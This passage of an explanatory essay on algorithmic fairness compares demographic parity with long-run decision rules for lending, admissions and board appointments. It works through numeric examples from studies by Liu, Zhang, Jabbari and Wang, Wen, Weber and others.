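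A recovery would not prove that equality had become self-sustaining, because some institutions may still give some preference. *The Waning of Racial Preferences at American Law Schools, 2021-2025* (2026) estimates that preferences for Black applicants to American law schools had fallen by only about half by the 2024–25 admissions cycle. The estimate relies on results that applicants report themselves on a website (extract in Reason, 2026), so it could be wrong if those applicants are not typical. If it is roughly right, enrolment after 2023 still reflects a weaker preference at some institutions, and removing that preference entirely could reduce Black enrolment further.

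## Decision rules designed for the long run

Racial preferences changed who entered selective universities, and much of that change disappeared when the preferences ended. Equal acceptance rates affect later qualifications only indirectly, so researchers have proposed rules that target later scores, qualifications or well-being instead. These rules need more information than demographic parity does, mainly about how people respond to decisions.

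### Helping B within a profit limit

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then raise B's mean score as far as that budget allows:

maximise Δμ_B, subject to U_max − U ≤ δ

Here U_max is the unconstrained bank's profit and δ is the budget. The bank treats A as it would without a rule. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy for B is a threshold. Its acceptance rate is the rate at which B's outcome curve peaks or the highest rate the budget allows, whichever is lower.

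The table applies this to the three-score example, with B at 18% of the population.

| Policy | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Bank's profit per 100 applicants | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90% | 30% | 39.6 | +15.75 |
| Budget of 0.45 | 90% | 40% | 39.15 | +17.6 |
| Budget of 0.9 or more | 90% | 50% | 38.7 | +19.5 |
| Parity | 90% | 90% | 24.3 | −4.5 |

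A larger budget would not lead to over-lending, because the bank stops at the peak. But the rule is designed to improve B's position, not to make the groups equal. At the peak, the gap in mean scores still grows by 27.75 points, compared with 31.5 without a rule.

The bank has to know the chance of repayment at each score and how a loan changes that score. Liu and colleagues leave it to later work to develop rules that can tolerate errors in this knowledge.

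Some of this lending may pay for itself, because a loan to someone just below the break-even point costs the bank almost nothing now, and even a small later benefit can outweigh that cost. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a version of this for a rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. If accepting B's break-even applicants makes them less costly to the bank later than rejecting them would, some positive weight on fairness leaves both the bank and B better off than no weight. Under parity, the bank's later gain on B must also exceed its loss on A.

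### Changing the thresholds or changing the response

In their 2020 model of hidden qualifications, Zhang and colleagues consider three other interventions. An institution can keep parity but choose a different common acceptance rate. It can drop parity and set separate policies that lead to equal qualification rates. The third intervention is to help people become or stay qualified.

Suppose B responds to decisions as in the earlier single-group example of the leg-up effect. Its long-run qualification rate is then 25% + a/4, where a is the group's acceptance rate. Each of A's four probabilities is 0.05 higher, so A's long-run qualification rate is 37.5% + a/4.

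| Intervention | Acceptance rates, A and B | Long-run qualification rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parity | 50%, 50% | 50%, 37.5% |
| Looser parity | 70%, 70% | 55%, 42.5% |
| Separate policies | 30%, 80% | 45%, 45% |
| Parity, with support that raises B's chances by 0.05 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

In the example, loosening the parity rule raises both groups' qualification rates because the leg-up effect dominates, but the gap between the groups remains 12.5 points. If lack of motivation dominated, the institution would need to be stricter to raise the rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that loosening or tightening the rule, whichever suits the dominant effect, raises both groups' long-run rates, provided there is only one equilibrium. The institution gives up some immediate gain, but its total gain may not fall.

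Separate policies close the gap, but only by keeping acceptance rates 50 points apart. They work only if the groups' achievable qualification rates overlap. Under the leg-up effect, a group's lowest and highest long-run rates come from rejecting everyone and accepting everyone:

lowest = T₀₀/(1 − T₁₀ + T₀₀)

highest = T₀₁/(1 − T₁₁ + T₀₁)

These formulas give 25% to 50% for B and 37.5% to 62.5% for A, so any common rate from 37.5% to 50% is possible. If A's chances were 0.15 higher than B's instead of 0.05, A's range would be 62.5% to 87.5%. The ranges would then not overlap, so no threshold policy could make the groups equal, and B would need direct support.

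Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four probabilities in a group raises its long-run qualification rate. Support can therefore make parity compatible with equal qualifications, but only if it helps B more than A. In their credit simulation, they raised the chance that a borrower who could not repay would become creditworthy after getting a loan. Repayment rates rose in both groups, but under the unconstrained policy the gap between them sometimes changed little.

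The simulation of reoffending, where "acceptance" meant jail, also included stricter and looser thresholds. When jail made everyone less likely to reoffend, jailing more people lowered the reoffending rate in every case that settled. When it made everyone more likely to reoffend, jailing fewer people lowered the rate in 99% of cases. When it made likely reoffenders less likely to reoffend but others more likely, jailing fewer people lowered the rate in only 37% of cases, and jailing more people lowered it in only 28%. These runs did not separate the groups or impose parity.

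### Limiting the gap in mean scores

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, by Jabbari and Wang, uses Liu and colleagues' lending model but replaces parity with a limit on the gap in mean scores after the decisions:

|new mean of A − new mean of B| ≤ α

Acceptance rates may differ by any amount. The "price of fairness" is the largest share of its unconstrained profit that the bank can lose because of this limit.

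In a single round, limiting the gap between the groups' mean scores can cost the bank nearly all of its profit. Suppose everyone in A is certain to repay and everyone in B has a 50% chance. A repayment adds 100 points to the borrower's score and earns the bank one unit, while a default does the reverse. On average, loans to B earn nothing and leave its mean score unchanged. If A starts one point ahead and the gap may not exceed five points after the round, the bank can lend to only 4% of A and loses 96% of its profit. The other 96% of A miss loans that would have helped them, and B gains nothing.

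This example simplifies the one in Jabbari and Wang's proof. Both depend on a tiny difference in scores corresponding to a huge difference in the chance of repayment, so they show what is possible but not what is typical.

Jabbari and Wang also prove that if the bank may not make loans that harm both itself and the borrower, the limit can cost it much of its profit even when the groups are almost identical. This requires a very tight limit. Suppose only 2% of each group are like the people in the example and everyone else would be harmed by a loan. Lending to all of A's good borrowers would widen the gap by only two points, so a five-point limit would cost the bank nothing. A limit of 0.1 points would again cost it 96% of its profit.

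A loan with an expected loss can lead to profitable loans in later rounds. In the three-score example, the bank expects to lose 0.25 units on an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying. If those who repay move up to a 90% chance, each earns the bank an expected 0.5 units in the next round. Over two rounds, the bank gains an expected 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125 units per original applicant.

Jabbari and Wang's first investment policy lends to everyone whose expected score would rise, including people on whom the bank expects an immediate loss. It continues lending to them as long as they never default. They prove that this policy works over a long enough period under four conditions:

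- The bank never lends to anyone if it expects both a loss for itself and a fall in their score.
- The people eligible for loans contribute at least β points more to A's mean than to B's.
- No eligible person's chance of failure exceeds β/(N × the maximum score), where N is a large constant.
- Each success cuts the chance of failure by at least two-thirds, and people with the maximum score never fail.

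According to the theorem, the gap in mean scores then shrinks by more than β/2 with at least 99% probability. The price of fairness falls to a small multiple of the initial chance of failure, provided the permitted gap is large enough to allow for people who never get loans.

The third condition is very strict. With scores from 0 to 100, β = 20 and N only 10, no eligible person could have more than a 2% chance of defaulting. The bank would expect to lose money on such a person only if a default cost more than 49 times what a repayment earned.

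The result about the gap also depends on an unstated assumption that the same share of each group is eligible for loans. Suppose 90% of A and 50% of B start with a score of 90 and eventually reach 100, while everyone else stays at 40. A's mean rises from 85 to 94 and B's from 65 to 70, so the gap grows from 20 points to 24. The proof accounts for the scores of people who never get loans, but not for B having a larger share of these people.

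A second policy needs neither the third nor the fourth condition because it lends to each person many times before updating their score, so that luck averages out. It assumes that every loan raises the expected score by at least one point, so nobody is expected to be harmed. If a success adds 2 points, a failure removes 10 and the process runs for 100 rounds, the theorem requires about 277 loans per person in each round.

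The simulation gave more encouraging results, even though the chance of success rose too slowly with the score to meet the fourth condition. It followed one million artificial people for 100 rounds, with mean scores of 90 in A and 70 in B. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a myopic lender or either of two lenders that limited the gap in every round.

However, the lender broke even at a 50% chance of repayment and B's average was 70%, so lending to nearly everyone was profitable from the start. The experiment did not test whether a bank could recover from making many unprofitable loans. Jabbari and Wang used the real credit scores only in their one-round experiments, and none of the lenders followed demographic parity.

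### Parity over time instead of in every round

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, keep the aim of equal acceptance but apply it to the whole sequence of decisions. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which a person's next state depends only on their current state and the decision made about them. The bank maximises its long-run gain, subject to equal values for A and B of

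(1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·P(accepted in round t)

where t starts at 0 and γ, a number below 1, makes later rounds count for less. If γ is 0.9, the first five rounds carry 41% of the weight. A bank that always accepts 50% of A could accept only 30% of B in those rounds, as long as it accepted 64% of B afterwards.

A linear program finds the best policy exactly if the bank knows how people respond, there are finitely many possible states, and group membership never changes. For more complex cases, Wen and colleagues use simulation to search through policies, but this search may miss the best one.

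The test of the search method used a lending model in which some parameters were estimated from credit scores and others were chosen by hand. The permitted gap between white borrowers and a combined group of black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers was 0.10.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, with no fairness rule | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, assuming decisions don't change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
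| Parity, accounting for how decisions change applicants | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The second bank exceeded the limit because it ignored the response, although accounting for it cost almost nothing. The test measured loans received but not whether borrowers ended up better off.

When nobody knows how people respond, Wen and colleagues suggest starting with the last policy in the table. It satisfies parity whatever the responses are, and the bank can use the results to estimate those responses and choose a better policy. With ten possible states, five decisions per applicant, a permitted gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires more than 100 billion applicants under their formula. This is a worst-case figure, and Wen and colleagues call the approach naive.

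Valdrighi and colleagues describe algorithms that learn by trial and error which policies are fair in the long term, when some decisions can be made at random. A 2026 method by Jin and colleagues adjusts the training objective so that repeated retraining reduces unfairness. In practice, both would have to learn partly from people already affected by an imperfect policy.

### Guarantees from past outcomes

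Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, avoid modelling the response by using records of what happened after earlier decisions. A bank might know each applicant's savings rate two years after its decision. The ELF algorithm then looks for the most accurate new model that meets a condition such as

average later savings in B ≥ average under the old model

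The user can set a separate condition for each group and choose the acceptable risk of error, say 10%. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It uses part of the data to choose a promising model.
2. It estimates that model's effects by reweighting the remaining data. If the old model accepted 20% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would accept 60%, each accepted applicant counts three times and each rejected one counts half.
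3. It returns the new model only if a statistical test shows, with the chosen confidence, that the model meets the condition. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Weber and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model that violates the condition stays within the chosen risk. They also prove that, with enough data, the algorithm will find an acceptable model if one exists. The old model must have made, at least occasionally, every kind of decision the new one might make. Responses must also have stayed the same since the bank collected the data, which is harder to ensure when outcomes take years to appear.

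ELF was tested on records of young people leaving American foster care, to predict who would have a full-time job. In 500 trials with the risk set at 10% for each of two racial groups, every model ELF returned met both conditions. Models trained to satisfy parity or other standard fairness rules always failed at least one. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, but found one 91% of the time with 4,096. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, while the other methods exceeded 90%. The gap shrank with more data.

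Weber and colleagues generated the later outcomes in this test artificially, by adding random noise to a multiple of the model's prediction for each person. Meeting the conditions therefore meant giving each group at least as many positive predictions as before. The test supports the statistical guarantee, but it is not evidence that parity harms young people leaving care.

### Parity as a goal or as a rule for every round

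These methods raise the question of whether to require equal acceptance now or work towards it. Schwöbel and Remmers argue for treating parity as a long-term goal, using the example of women on European company boards. Quotas there usually set a share of seats to reach within a few years. They argue that the policy has not achieved equality if a company needs the quota for every appointment because the pool of qualified candidates never changes. They prefer temporary measures that lead to parity without a permanent rule, in line with a United Nations convention under which such measures end once they have achieved equal opportunity and treatment. Hu and Chen's temporary hiring rule has the same aim.

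A goal for the end state can conflict with parity along the way. Suppose a ten-seat board has one woman and replaces two randomly chosen members each year. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the company appoints one of each, women's expected share takes seven years to pass 40%. Appointing only women would take two years but break parity in both.

There are also reasons to require parity in every round. Someone who applies this year may not benefit from equality ten years later. Zhang and colleagues note that short-term violations of a fairness rule may lead to costly lawsuits. Parity in each round may also help reach the long-term goal by changing the applicant pool. Schwöbel and Remmers cite evidence that women in visible positions can make other women more willing to compete.

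The choice depends partly on why the groups differ. If they respond differently to decisions, as in the example of separate policies, a decision-maker may have to choose between equal acceptance rates and equal qualifications unless group B receives other support.

### Wrong models and delayed costs

A rule designed around people's responses can do harm if the institution predicts those responses incorrectly. If an institution loosened parity from 50% to 70% expecting a leg-up effect, but an equally strong lack-of-motivation effect occurred instead, both groups' long-run qualification rates would fall by five points rather than rise by five. Liu and colleagues' budget rule can also fail this way. If a repayment added only half as many points as the bank assumed, lending to 50% of B would help the group less than the unconstrained policy does.

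Re-imposing parity does not avoid this problem, because people respond to the rule whether or not it accounts for their response. But a decision-maker can comply with parity without predicting how anyone will respond. That may justify choosing parity when predictions are poor, but only where accepting unqualified people does little harm.

Long-run rules can also harm current applicants. In the three-score example, raising B's acceptance rate from 30% to 50% adds 15 borrowers who repay and five who default for every 100 members of B. B's mean score rises, but each of those five loses 150 points. Under Wen and colleagues' rule, B can receive fewer loans at first in return for more later, and some early applicants may have stopped applying by then. Jabbari and Wang's argument holds only if the lender can absorb early losses.

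Limits on each round of decisions can protect current applicants. Requiring parity in every round keeps acceptance rates equal across groups, or nearly equal if the requirement is loose. Weber and colleagues explain how to combine conditions on later outcomes with ordinary fairness rules. Each added limit makes it more likely that no policy meets them all.

Long-run promises are also harder to audit than parity. A goal for later scores or savings may take years to check, and the auditor needs outcomes for rejected applicants too. With γ at 0.9, a bank could accept 30% of B and 50% of A for five rounds and still say it intended to comply, because 59% of the weight would lie in later rounds. An auditor could ask for interim targets and for the acceptance rates a single threshold would produce. Those rates would help show whether the groups were moving towards parity without the rule, although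 they would depend on the accuracy of the scores.
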